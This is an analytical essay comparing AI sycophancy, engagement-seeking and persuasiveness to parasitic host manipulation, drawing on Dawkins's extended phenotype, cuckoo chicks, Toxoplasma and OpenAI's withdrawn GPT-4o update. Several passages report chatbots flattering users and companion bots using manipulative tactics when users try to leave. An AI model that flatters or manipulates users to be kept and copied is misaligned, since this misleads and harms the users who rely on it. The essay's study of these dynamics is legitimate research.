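# Host manipulation and extended phenotypes as a model for AI traits that increase their own copying

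## The proposal and the biology and machine learning behind it

Some parasites change the behavior of the animals they infect in ways that help the parasite spread. Biologists call this host manipulation. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins counted such changes among the parasite's own traits, as part of its "extended phenotype", meaning the effects that a gene has outside the body that carries it and that influence how many copies of the gene come to exist. AI models also depend on others to spread. A language model's copying machinery consists of the people, firms, software and datacenters that store, run, adapt and release it. Several traits of present models, including flattery, persuasiveness and the ability to hold attention, may lead people to keep and copy the models that have them. The proposal is to treat these traits as manipulation of the copying machinery, in the same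 sense that a parasite manipulates its host.

Suppose a firm trains two variants of a chatbot that differ only in how much they flatter. A small group of users tries both and rates the more flattering one higher, so the firm releases that variant to everyone, shelves the other, and later builds its next model on the released one. For a large product, this means a lot of copying. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a company statement from spring 2025, puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

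OpenAI had just been through a similar case, which it describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 it launched an update because the users who had tried it liked it, although some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it was too sycophantic. Unlike in the imagined case, flattery was not the only difference between the old and new versions, since the update combined several changes.

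It is hard to say who acted on whom here. The users acted on the model through their ratings, which determined which variant was released. The firm designed the test and chose to follow the result. But the flattery also acted on the users by raising their ratings, which led to the release and so to more copies of the model that flatters. These descriptions can all be true at once, and they leave open which step explains why the chatbot flatters in the first place.

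A model's lack of motives does little to weaken the comparison with parasites, since a fungus has no motives either. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues roughly that a model cannot act on anyone in the relevant sense because it has no motives. On this account, human raters rewarded cheerful, supportive answers and the model learned to give them, so the word "sycophancy" wrongly suggests a strategy of ingratiation. If anyone is using flattery to an end, it is a developer who exploits an agreeable model to keep customers comfortable and engaged. The essay *Persona Parasitology*, which applies parasitology to chatbot characters that users pass on to one another, also separates intent from spread. It argues that a character that sincerely wants peaceful coexistence could still belong to a pattern that spreads at its users' expense. The comparison does need a history of copying in which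 the trait affected what was copied.

### Selection, genes and parasites

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions that such a history requires. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity). While all three hold, the population will evolve.

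The conditions are very general. Lewontin named no mechanism of inheritance, and thought the argument would work equally well for genes or for culture. He also didn't specify why one type should out-reproduce another. Resources don't have to be scarce, since two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

One of his examples closely resembles the situation of AI models. Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single molecule of RNA into a mixture of chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and mutants that it copied faster took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that inhibits the copying. Without the inhibitor, both the mutant and the original doubled every minute. With it, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. If growth continued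 at those rates from equal starting numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 1,400 to 1 after 41 minutes. Another mutant did well when building blocks were scarce, and the proposed explanation was that it made the enzyme more efficient by altering the enzyme's shape. If that explanation is right, the molecule raised its own rate of copying by changing the machinery that copied it. It was hardly a parasite, though, because an enzyme has no interests that a parasite could harm.

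Selection can also change a population when heredity is quite weak. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), two parents have sizes 0.75 and 1. The smaller has three offspring with an average size of 0.85, and the larger has four with an average of 0.9, so only a fifth of the difference between the parents passes to the next generation. The average size still rises, from 0.875 to about 0.879. This matters for AI because a firm's new model may resemble its predecessor only loosely.

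The two chatbots meet Lewontin's conditions as long as the firm's later models inherit some of the winner's flattery. Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among AI developers satisfies these conditions and will therefore favor selfish systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that the conditions are only a minimum, and that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more people direct it with foresight. They compare AI development to domestication, in which humans control reproduction and select the traits they want. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, likewise separate "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment.

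A gene is a unit of hereditary information, in organisms usually a stretch of DNA. The phenotype is what genes and environment together produce, such as the shape of a body or the way an animal behaves. Differences in phenotype affect survival and reproduction, but what organisms pass on to the next generation is mostly their genes. A language model's nearest counterpart to genes is the file of learned numbers that makes it what it is, and its nearest counterpart to a phenotype is its behavior in conversation. *Persona Parasitology* instead takes the parasite to be a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, and treats the chatbot character as a symptom of it. Both the file and the pattern are more like viruses than bacteria, since they rely on outside machinery to reproduce. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls such things scaffolded reproducers.

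A parasite lives in or on another organism, its host, and harms it by taking its resources. Virulence is the amount of harm the parasite does. A mutualist also lives in close association with a partner, but both benefit. Either kind of organism can change its partner's behavior, so a biologist can't tell them apart from that change alone. For example, a flower changes where a bee flies, and the bee spreads the plant's pollen, but the relationship is mutualistic because the bee gets food.

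This balance is harder to work out for a chatbot, because the "host" is several parties with different interests. Bad advice delivered with praise may harm a user, while the firm that makes the copies collects the subscription fee.

### How a firm makes and copies a model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of connected processing units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and copying the finished weights copies the model. A checkpoint is a set of weights that engineers save during training so that they can test it, return to it or continue training from it.

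*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of training. Developers first train a network on an immense collection of text and other data, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it, training it further on additional data to suit a task or to make it more useful in general. A further step, preference training, adjusts the model toward answers that people, or a second model that imitates their ratings, score highly. In OpenAI's version, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

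A firm may deploy the model by running it on servers and letting customers use it through an app, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Developers then gather feedback and often fine-tune the existing version instead of starting again. This creates a lineage, a chain of models in which each derives from an earlier one and inherits traits from it.

Users' approval can therefore shape a model at two points. During preference training, approval changes the weights of a single model, which requires no competition between variants. At release, approval helps the firm choose which finished variant to copy and which to leave in storage. This choice is much more like natural selection than the training step is. The flattering model in the imagined case might have acquired its flattery from ratings during training, from the text it first learned on, or from a designer who wanted a friendly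 product. In any of these cases, the release would have multiplied it.

### Sycophancy, engagement and persuasiveness

Flattery, attention-holding and persuasion are separate traits, though they often occur together and are easy to confuse. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user more than is warranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, but also include excessive validation. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94 percent of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed considerably about which behaviors count as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues distinguish deferring to the user's position,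 such as dropping a correct answer after the user objects, from flattering the user as a person. They also distinguish doing either openly from doing it through tone, framing and omission. They treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and assume no intent behind it.

The definition of sycophancy can reverse a model's ranking. The SycEval benchmark measures whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, and it ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. In an experiment that Ye and colleagues cite, validating language mainly made users enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided factual statements mainly made their attitudes more extreme. Enjoyment seems more likely to lead to more copies, since people presumably give high ratings to what they enjoy.

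Engagement is how much and how often people use a system, measured in time, messages or return visits. It describes users' behavior, so the model's trait is its tendency to increase engagement. Flattery can increase it, but so can pleading with users to stay, which requires no agreement or praise. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research by Harvard Business School's De Freitas and two colleagues on companion apps. When users announced that they were leaving, the bots used at least one manipulative tactic in more than 37 percent of conversations. Between 11 and 20 percent of users, depending on the data set, said an explicit goodbye, so these farewells are common enough to matter.

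Persuasiveness is the capacity to change what people believe through communication, including honest argument. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) puts manipulative language model outputs that shape what users take to be true in a different category from those that prolong or repeat the interaction. A persuasive model may contradict its user, which is the opposite of sycophancy, or talk the user into logging off. Skill at persuading people on a political question also doesn't lead anyone to copy the model, unless customers choose it for that skill or it persuades people of its own merits.

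The word "manipulation" has different meanings in machine learning and biology. Bengio and colleagues define it as changing someone's beliefs or behavior to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness. In biology, host manipulation is a change in the host that the parasite causes and that evolved because it helps the parasite spread, and awareness plays no part in the definition. A chatbot could therefore manipulate users in the everyday sense without being copied more as a result.

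### A weak and a strong reading

On a weak reading of the proposal, traits such as sycophancy increase how often a model is copied because, other things being equal, people choose, keep and release models that have more of them. The strong reading adds that models have these traits because the traits increase copying, and that the traits work against the people who do the copying. The traits are analogous to host manipulation only on the strong reading.

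Researchers can test much of the weak reading on current models and users. They can vary how much a model flatters and record which version people prefer, whether they come back, and what firms do with the results. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues preferred the sycophantic models even when those models gave them bad advice. This supports the first step, that users prefer models that flatter them. To connect that preference to more copying, researchers still have to show that firms act on it when they decide which models to release.

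The strong reading needs evidence about a trait's history, because a trait that increases copying may be a by-product that arose and persisted for other reasons. If chatbots flatter because their training text is full of polite praise, and customers happen to like it, the weak reading is true and the strong one is false. To tell whether flattery is a by-product, one would want to know which variants a firm compared, why it rejected the ones it did, and whether flattery would have faded from later models if it had stopped earning approval. Firms rarely publish this information, though OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update gives part of it.

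Even a complete record of that kind would not settle whether interests conflict. A trait that breeders wanted would also persist because it led to more copies, and would also fade if they stopped selecting it. The strong reading therefore requires separate evidence of harm, and must specify whether the harm falls on the users whose approval drives the choice, the firm that makes the copies, or both.

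## Extended phenotypes: traits outside the body that carries the genes

On the strong reading, part of a user's response to a chatbot counts as a trait of the chatbot, even though the response takes place in the user's head. Dawkins defended an equally odd claim about animals in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), starting from the way geneticists already talked.

### From genes to dams

Geneticists often speak of a "gene for" a trait, such as red eyes in a fly. They mean that flies with one version of the gene tend to have redder eyes than flies with another, not that one gene builds the eye. Dawkins used the phrase liberally in this sense. As the philosopher David Spurrett explains in *The Extended Cuckoo*, Dawkins called a gene "for" an outcome if it made the outcome more likely under typical conditions, which include the animal's other genes and its surroundings. A researcher can establish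 this without knowing how the gene has its effect.

A gene always affects a trait through a chain of causes. In a spider, a gene may change a protein, which changes how some nerve cells grow, which changes how the spider moves its legs, which changes the shape of its web. A conventional geneticist would call the leg movements part of the phenotype but not the web. Dawkins thought the choice of which link to study was somewhat arbitrary, and that stopping every chain at the surface of the body was arbitrary too. He judged an effect by whether it helped the gene into the next generation. A gene might do this by giving a male bird of paradise a blue tail feather that attracts females, or by causing a male bowerbird to paint his bower, the structure in which he courts, with the juice of blue berries.

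Selection can favor a gene for its effects outside the body in the same way as for its effects inside it. As an invented example, suppose that half the beavers in a valley carry a version of a gene that makes them build slightly higher dams. They leave an average of 2.2 surviving offspring each, and the other beavers leave 2.0. If every offspring simply inherits its parent's version, about 52.4 percent of the next generation will carry the high-dam version. The calculation would be the same for a gene that gave beavers sharper teeth and had the same effect on their number of offspring.

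A gene's effects outside the body that carries it can include the behavior of other animals. Dawkins's simplest case was rabies. Infected animals bite more, and the virus travels in saliva, so the biting plausibly spreads the virus without benefiting the animal that bites. He generalized this into what he called his central theorem, that an animal's behavior tends to promote the survival of the genes "for" that behavior, whether or not those genes are in that animal's body.

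The theorem allows the behavior to be a trait of the host as well as the parasite. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, a sketch of an imaginary research center, Dawkins points out that genes from several organisms can affect a single phenotype, and that geneticists already have the mathematics to add up the effects of many genes. How often a rabid dog bites depends on the dog's genes as well as the virus's. Similarly, a user's return to a flattering chatbot could be partly a trait of the model and partly an expression of the user's character.

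### Artifacts, inside jobs and action at a distance

The imaginary center has three wings, one for each kind of extended phenotype that Dawkins recognized. The first is a museum of artifacts, which displays nests, webs and bowers next to the body parts that do similar work. The second is a laboratory that studies parasites whose genes affect the bodies and behavior of their hosts. The third is a laboratory that studies "action at a distance", where one animal influences another without touching it, including all animal communication.

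A parasite inside its host can act directly on the host's chemistry. *Toxoplasma*, which infects rodents, and *Ophiocordyceps*, which infects ants, are the best-known parasites said to change behavior from inside, but some of the clearest genetic evidence comes from plants. *Extended phenotype of phytoplasmas in eukaryotic systems* (Priyadharshini, Sandhya and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on phytoplasmas, bacteria that live in plants and travel between them in sap-sucking insects called leafhoppers. One phytoplasma gene codes for a protein, SAP54, that makes the plant break down proteins it needs to form flowers. Infected plants grow leafy structures where the flowers should be.

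When researchers put the SAP54 gene alone into uninfected plants, these also grew leafy flowers, and leafhoppers preferred to reproduce on them. Infection no longer turned flowers into leaves in mutant plants that lacked the host protein through which SAP54 works. These results link a known gene in one organism to a known change in another, and the change plausibly benefits the bacterium, which needs leafhoppers to reach new plants. Comparable evidence for behavior came more slowly. In a 2013 review of the book *Host manipulation by parasites*, Cloutier noted that the genes of gall-making insects were known to control the galls that plants grow around them, but that such genetic control had not yet been shown for parasites that manipulate behavior.

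### The cuckoo chick

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes out the other eggs and chicks, and the foster parents, often much smaller birds such as reed warblers, keep feeding it. Dawkins wrote that the chick's "ports of entry are the host's sense organs," since it can't release chemicals into a warbler's brain. He still saw no sensible reason to deny that cuckoo genes have phenotypic effects in a warbler's body.

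Biologists have tested the effects of a cuckoo chick's appearance and calls separately. In Spain, cuckoo chicks have bright orange mouths, and rufous bush chats bring more food to their own chicks if researchers dye the chicks' mouths orange. Reed warblers in England ignore the dye, Spurrett reports, but respond to sound. Times Higher Education describes how Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble of the University of Cambridge replaced a host's brood with a single blackbird chick. The foster parents brought it one chick's share of food. When the researchers added a recording of a cuckoo chick's call, the parents brought enough for a whole brood. The cuckoo's rapid "si-si-si" resembles the noise of several hungry chicks. Since the cuckoo was absent, its size and appearance can't explain the extra food.

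A warbler's own chicks don't call like this because begging uses energy and can attract predators, and a chick that takes more than its share harms siblings that carry many of the same genes. A cuckoo chick has no relatives in the nest, so it mostly avoids that last disadvantage. Warbler parents and their own chicks also have somewhat different interests over food, but a cuckoo's success does nothing for the warbler's genes.

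The cuckoo chick's begging call doesn't work on every bird. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played cuckoo calls at the nests of barn swallows in northeastern China, where swallows only occasionally raise cuckoos. Males fed their chicks less often when they heard cuckoo calls than when they heard swallow chicks or no recording, although the researchers had expected the calls to increase feeding. Females also fed less often when they heard cuckoos raised by warblers, but not clearly less often when they heard a cuckoo raised by swallows. The recording of the swallow-raised cuckoo came from a single chick and was made on a mobile phone. The cuckoo recordings were also somewhat quieter than the swallow ones, but that can't easily explain why males fed less than they did with no recording. Tian and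 colleagues suggest that signals suited to a cuckoo's usual host can be a handicap with an unusual one.

Some cuckoos can adjust their calls to their host. Young Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos normally sound like fairy-wren chicks, but when researchers moved them to thornbill nests, their calls changed until they sounded much like thornbill chicks, according to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*. A chick's call may therefore suit its host because of selection over many generations, changes during the chick's own life, or both. A cuckoo can also influence the behavior of several hosts. *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* reports an experiment in which magpies other than the foster parents provided 43 percent of the observed feedings.

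Hosts can also resist manipulation. The University of Cambridge, describing its researchers' work, reports that fairy-wrens abandon the cuckoo chick at 40 percent of nests. The female stops feeding the chick and starts a new nest. She is more likely to do this if the chick's begging call sounds wrong, and she gets better at spotting cuckoos as she gains experience with her own young. But not all manipulation provokes such defenses. Cloutier describes a distinction between arms races, in which hosts get better at detecting cuckoos and cuckoos get better at mimicry, and the fine-tuning of a chick's demands for food, which typically leads to no counter-adaptation in the host.

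Much like the cuckoo chick, a chatbot can affect a user only from outside the body, through words, voices and images, and it depends on responses the user already has. Warblers bring more food to a noisy nest because in most nests more noise means more chicks. People enjoy praise and tend to trust those who give it, which is usually reasonable among friends. In both cases, a normally reliable signal can be misleading when it comes from a different source. A parasite inside the body doesn't have to rely on such a signal. Researchers who vary only a chatbot's flattery are doing much the same as the Cambridge biologists who kept the chick and changed the sound.

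The comparison with cuckoos fails when it comes to copying. A cuckoo fed by warblers later breeds without them, but an AI model depends on a firm to copy it. That adds at least one step to the causal chain, where people can decide to ignore the user's approval.

### How far a phenotype extends

The chain can run through webs, warblers and firms, but an effect counts as an extended phenotype only if it is at least a candidate for an adaptation, meaning a trait that selection has favored because it benefits the gene versions responsible for it. Asked whether buildings qualify, Dawkins answered in "Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended" (2004) that they don't. Architects differ in their genes, and some of those differences might affect what they design, but a building's success or failure doesn't change how common the architect's genes become. In terms of the beaver example, architects with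 either version of the gene have equally many offspring whatever their buildings are like, so each version's share stays at 50 percent.

This restriction excludes most of what a chatbot does. Suppose a model praises a bad business plan and the user loses money. If nobody records the user's reaction, and the loss doesn't affect which variant the firm keeps or how widely the firm runs it, then the loss is not an extended phenotype of the model, just as a cathedral is not an extended phenotype of its architect. The loss may still be a serious harm, since whether an effect counts as a model's trait doesn't depend on how much it affects people.

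Effects that fail Dawkins's test can still change the course of evolution. In niche construction, organisms alter their environment and so alter natural selection on themselves or others. *The niche construction perspective* requires that an organism significantly modify its surroundings and that the modification influence selection on some organism. For this to affect evolution, a population must then change in response. The modification need not benefit the organism that made it.

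Wells, in *The extended phenotype(s)*, writes that Dawkins groups a beaver's dam with the beaver's genes, whereas niche construction theory places it in the beaver's environment, where it can exert selection on the beaver and its descendants. Conventional theory, as Laland and Sterelny (2006) describe it, models the evolution of dam building solely through its benefits to the genes for dam building. But the lake behind a dam also changes which other traits are useful to the beavers that live in it, including traits unrelated to building. In practice, the terms "extended phenotype" and "niche construction" get mixed up. Priyadharshini and colleagues, for example, list beaver dams as an extended phenotype and give niche construction as the mechanism.

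Dawkins objected in 2004 that the term "niche construction" covered both engineering that benefits the engineer and mere side effects, which he preferred to call "niche changing". The philosopher Kim Sterelny similarly distinguished an animal's control over its environment from its mere effects on it. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman replied in *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction* (2005) that side effects can matter as much as adaptations. Their best example is a snail in the Negev desert that eats lichens growing under the surface of rocks. The snails have to swallow rock to reach the lichens, and together they turn about a metric ton of rock per hectare into soil each year. The soil is a side effect of their feeding, yet it affects the plants and animals of the whole desert.

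Laland and colleagues also argued that dams evolve differently from teeth, because a dam can outlast its builder and later generations then inherit an environment that earlier ones made. In their models, this inheritance produces time lags and momentum in evolution. They wanted a theory in which organism and environment shape each other, and they thought it would suggest new hypotheses. They conceded that selection can shape adaptations in a way that it doesn't shape side effects, which is why a weaverbird's nest has a complex structure and a heap of detritus does not.

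So the two approaches disagree less about the facts than about which facts deserve attention. On the strong reading, flattery exists because of the copies it brings, so Dawkins's narrower concept is the right one. Niche construction would cover the possibility that years of flattering chatbots lead people to expect praise, and that raters then begin to reward it in every firm's models. That would change selection on chatbots in general, but it would give no special advantage to the variants that caused the change.

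### Manipulation through tools

Dawkins considered two ways one organism's genes could control another's behavior, through the senses or from inside the body. Spurrett argues that there is a third, which is to interfere with the part of an agent's thinking that takes place outside its head. This depends on the view, held by some philosophers, that people and animals do part of their thinking with things around them. A navigator, for example, can find a ship's direction by drawing a straight line on a suitable chart instead of doing a difficult calculation.

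Spurrett imagines a reed warbler that counts its feeding trips by putting a marker in the nest after each one. It stops for the day at three markers and clears them away the next morning. Cuckoo chicks already throw eggs out of the nest. If a chick also threw out a marker whenever it saw more than one, the count would never reach three and the warbler would keep feeding it. The chick wouldn't need to look or sound any different. No known warbler does this, but some real cases come close. Web-building spiders use their webs to detect and locate prey, and some jumping spiders hunt them by vibrating those webs. The jumping spiders provoke smaller web-builders into a full attack, but use a different vibration on larger ones, which come to look without attacking.

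Spurrett therefore predicts that a form of manipulation will probably occur if it brings its producer a net benefit and the relevant kind of selection can arrive at it. The producer could be a company rather than a gene, and a company can plan, pay for failed prototypes, and test new versions of a product on some of its users. Spurrett's examples include slot machines that show misleadingly many near misses, and evidence that YouTube's recommendations amplified conspiracy theories, which earned Google advertising revenue when people kept watching.

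Sterelny doubts that shared tools are much at risk. Someone might tamper with one man's notebook, but changing the maps in a subway station would take a lot of effort just to mislead one passenger, and the many people who use the maps make them more reliable. Spurrett accepts this for subway maps but replies that a casino controls everything its customers see, and that a company can have similar control inside a single app. His reply seems right for chatbots, where each user gets a separate conversation that few other people will check. The general prediction is harder to assess, because anyone can explain a missing case of manipulation by saying that it would have taken too many resources or that selection couldn't produce it.

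The argument makes chatbot users look more exposed to manipulation than the cuckoo comparison alone suggests. A user may rely on a chatbot to remember earlier decisions, compare options or judge a draft. In Spurrett's example the chick and the marker are separate, but here the chatbot does part of the user's thinking and is also the possible manipulator. It could influence the user's choice by slanting a comparison, without any flattery. Spurrett, however, separates manipulation in general from extended phenotypes, which must come from natural selection. If a company deliberately designs a chatbot to keep people talking, that can be manipulation by the company without being an extended phenotype of the model.

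### What takes the place of the gene

Dawkins's reasoning doesn't depend on DNA. In his review of Dawkins's book for the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith argued that we should expect any entity that replicates accurately to have phenotypes that help it survive. To apply the idea to a language model, we have to identify something that plays the role of the gene. It must meet Lewontin's three conditions, and its versions must spread at different rates because they differ in how much they make a model flatter users.

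The file of weights is the obvious candidate for the role of the gene, but it is more like a whole genome because all the model's traits are copied together. A firm that chooses a variant for its better code also gets that variant's flattery. A smaller pattern within the weights might cause the flattery, but firms don't copy such patterns separately. The role of the gene might also be played by something outside the weights, such as the training data and scoring rules that a firm reuses for its next model, or text that calls up a particular persona.

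In *From replicators to heritably varying phenotypic traits* (2004), the biologist Eva Jablonka proposes starting from traits that vary and recur across generations, and from the things that reproduce, instead of from replicators such as genes. On that approach, it might be enough to show that the successors of flattering models tend to flatter, and the choice of replicator could wait. But if users come back because of the praise, it would still be unclear whether their return is an extended phenotype of the weights, the training recipe or the persona, and a change that helps one of these spread might not help the others.

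## How Toxoplasma and Ophiocordyceps change their hosts' behavior

The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* makes rats less afraid of the smell of cats, and the fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* makes ants climb a plant and bite into it before they die. Researchers have done many experiments on infected rodents, but the evidence that the new behavior helps the parasite is stronger for the ants.

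### How Toxoplasma spreads

*Toxoplasma* can infect any warm-blooded animal, but it reproduces sexually only in the intestines of domestic and wild cats. An infected cat sheds hardy, egg-like capsules in its feces. When a rat swallows some, the parasite multiplies quickly throughout its body and then forms cysts, mainly in the brain and muscles, which can last for life. The cycle is complete when a cat eats the rat. Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, explains that reaching a cat lets the parasite mix its genes with those of other parasites and produce capsules that can infect grazing animals, which don't eat meat.

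The parasite can also spread without cats. In *Who makes the decisions?*, Webster (2025) recalls testing a colony of rats that had lived for about three years in an outdoor enclosure that cats couldn't enter. About 35 percent were infected, the same share as among wild rats nearby, and she concluded that mothers had probably passed the parasite to their young. *Toxoplasma gondii infection enhances the kairomonal valence of rat urine* reports that infected male rats are more attractive to females, so sex may spread the parasite too. Getting a rat eaten lets the parasite reach a cat but stops that rat from spreading it in either of these ways, so it isn't obvious in advance how strongly selection would favor getting the rat eaten.

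### Rats and the smell of cats

Laboratory rats avoid cat urine even if their ancestors haven't met a cat for hundreds of generations. In an experiment published in 2000, Webster and her colleague Manuel Berdoy put rats one at a time into open-topped pens two meters square. The four corners smelled of the rat's own bedding, plain water, cat urine and rabbit urine. The researchers moved the smells around between tests and filmed each rat for a ten-hour night, and whoever scored the 670 hours of video didn't know which rats were infected with Toxoplasma. Uninfected rats strongly avoided the cat-scented areas. Infected rats were attracted to them, which the researchers hadn't expected.

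Vyas, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents*, repeated the finding in a smaller space. They released rats into a circular arena with bobcat urine in one quadrant and rabbit urine in the opposite one. They scored each rat by dividing its time in the bobcat quadrant by its total time in the two scented quadrants, so 0.5 meant indifference. Ten uninfected rats averaged 0.345, and ten infected rats averaged 0.611. Uninfected mice scored 0.144 and infected mice scored 0.435, so the infected mice lost most of their aversion to bobcat urine but weren't attracted to it.

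When Vyas and colleagues replaced the urine with a stronger smell, a towel and collar full of cat odor, infected and uninfected rats both stayed well away, with scores of 0.075 and 0.056. Infected mice, however, were attracted to a collar that a cat had worn. Both tests used only five animals per group, but the rats' response matters because a real cat presumably smells at least as strong as its collar, so a rat that lingers near a few drops of urine might still run from a cat.

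Vyas and colleagues also tested whether infection had simply made the animals ill or fearless. Infected rats avoided the middle of an open arena as much as uninfected ones did, froze as often at a tone they had learned to associate with electric shocks, and were just as good at finding a hidden platform in a water tank. Infected mice were still wary of food with an unfamiliar scent. Earlier, in *Parasite-altered behaviour* (1995), Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald had watched 36 rats compete for food and mates in an outdoor enclosure. Infection did not affect a rat's social rank or mating success, but infected rats explored new objects more.

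These results suggested that the parasite removes one particular fear without changing the rest of the animal's behavior. But Webster found that infected wild rats were more active and less wary of new food, whereas Vyas's laboratory animals showed neither change. The effects may also depend on conditions that researchers don't always control. *Effects of stress or infection on rat behavior show robust reversals* reports that a disturbance in the animals' surroundings can reverse such effects, though the infection experiments compared groups of only seven to ten rats.

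### A general loss of caution in mice

The main challenge to the idea of a specific effect comes from Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*. They gave male mice a long series of tests, and the infected mice were bolder than the uninfected ones in nearly all of them. On a raised, plus-shaped platform, infected mice spent more time on the arms without walls. When an experimenter put a gloved hand in the cage, uninfected mice tended to keep their distance or bury it, but infected mice walked up and touched it. Infected mice were also more willing to enter a compartment containing an anesthetized rat, a predator of mice.

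Whether infected mice seem specifically attracted to cats can depend on which other smells the experimenter offers. When bobcat urine was the only predator smell, infected mice were attracted to it, as in the earlier studies. Boillat and colleagues then built an arena with four chambers, which smelled of bobcat, fox, guinea pig and the mouse's own bedding. Infected mice left their own bedding more readily, but they spent the extra time with the fox and guinea pig smells and showed no special interest in the bobcat.

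The boldest mice had the most brain cysts and the strongest signs of inflammation. Infection changed the activity of 1,663 of the roughly 14,500 genes that Boillat and colleagues could detect in the brain, and many of those that became more active are immune genes. Mice infected with mutant parasites that form few cysts behaved almost normally. These results fit the view that the behavior is a side effect of a prolonged immune response to the infection, but they don't prove it. Mice with more cysts also have more of whatever proteins the parasite releases, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. They also point to *Eimeria vermiformis*, a gut parasite that makes mice less careful around predators. It never enters the brain and doesn't need a predator to eat its host, so its effect on mice is very unlikely to have evolved to get them eaten.

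Researchers who work with rats reply that mice are a poor test. In *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*, Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) note that laboratory mice often become visibly ill from *Toxoplasma* and may die of it, while rats usually seem healthy. A subtle change in behavior, they add, could be hard to see in a sick animal. This is a fair objection to applying the mouse results to rats, but it is a weaker defense of the earlier claims about mice, because Vyas and colleagues had also reported that infected mice showed a loss of fear specific to cats.

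A general loss of caution could still benefit the parasite. Boillat and colleagues argue that a bold mouse is easier for a cat to catch, and that if another predator or scavenger eats it instead, the parasite can survive in that animal. But the less specific the change is, the less it looks like an adaptation for getting rodents eaten by cats.

### Whether cats catch more infected rodents

Nobody has shown that cats eat infected rodents more often than uninfected ones under the same conditions. Webster writes that a direct predation study would obviously be unethical, and *Toxoplasma gondii infection enhances the kairomonal valence of rat urine* calls the comparison "ethically tenuous". Researchers have used rodents' response to cat urine as a stand-in for predation.

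Pardo Gil (2023), in *High prevalence rates of Toxoplasma gondii in cat-hunted small mammals*, came closest to the missing test by examining animals that pet cats in Switzerland had brought home. Seven of 63 water voles caught by cats carried the parasite's DNA, compared with none of 48 that people had trapped for other projects. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. However, the trapped voles came from other places and mostly other years, so they may have had less contact with the parasite. To check this, Pardo Gil looked for a tapeworm that voles get from cat feces. It was about as common in the trapped voles (29 percent) as in those caught by cats (23 percent), so both groups had lived near cats.

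The locations of the infected voles weaken the result further. Five of the seven came from Finstersee, a village that supplied only 17 of the 63 voles caught by cats. Only two of the other 46 were infected, which is not clearly different from none in 48. Pardo Gil points out that Finstersee has no more cats per household than the rest of the country, but a few cats that happened to be shedding the parasite then could still have contaminated the village. Pardo Gil acknowledges that settling the question would require cats and traps to catch voles at the same sites in the same season.

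Rodent experiments support the claim that *Toxoplasma* infection changes behavior in ways that would plausibly make a rodent easier to catch. Biologists often write as though someone had already shown that these changes increase transmission to cats. For example, Hafer-Hahmann (2026) mentions in the introduction to *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, a survey of parasitic worms, that *Toxoplasma* ensures its transmission to cats.

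### How Toxoplasma might change behavior

Many explanations of how Toxoplasma changes its hosts' behavior involve the amygdala, a brain region important for fear. Vyas and colleagues found cysts about twice as dense there as in the other regions they examined, but the differences were not significant when they compared all nine regions separately. Boillat and colleagues mapped the cysts in whole mouse brains and found them mostly in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in a pattern that varied from mouse to mouse. The parasite therefore seems unlikely to work by settling in one fear center.

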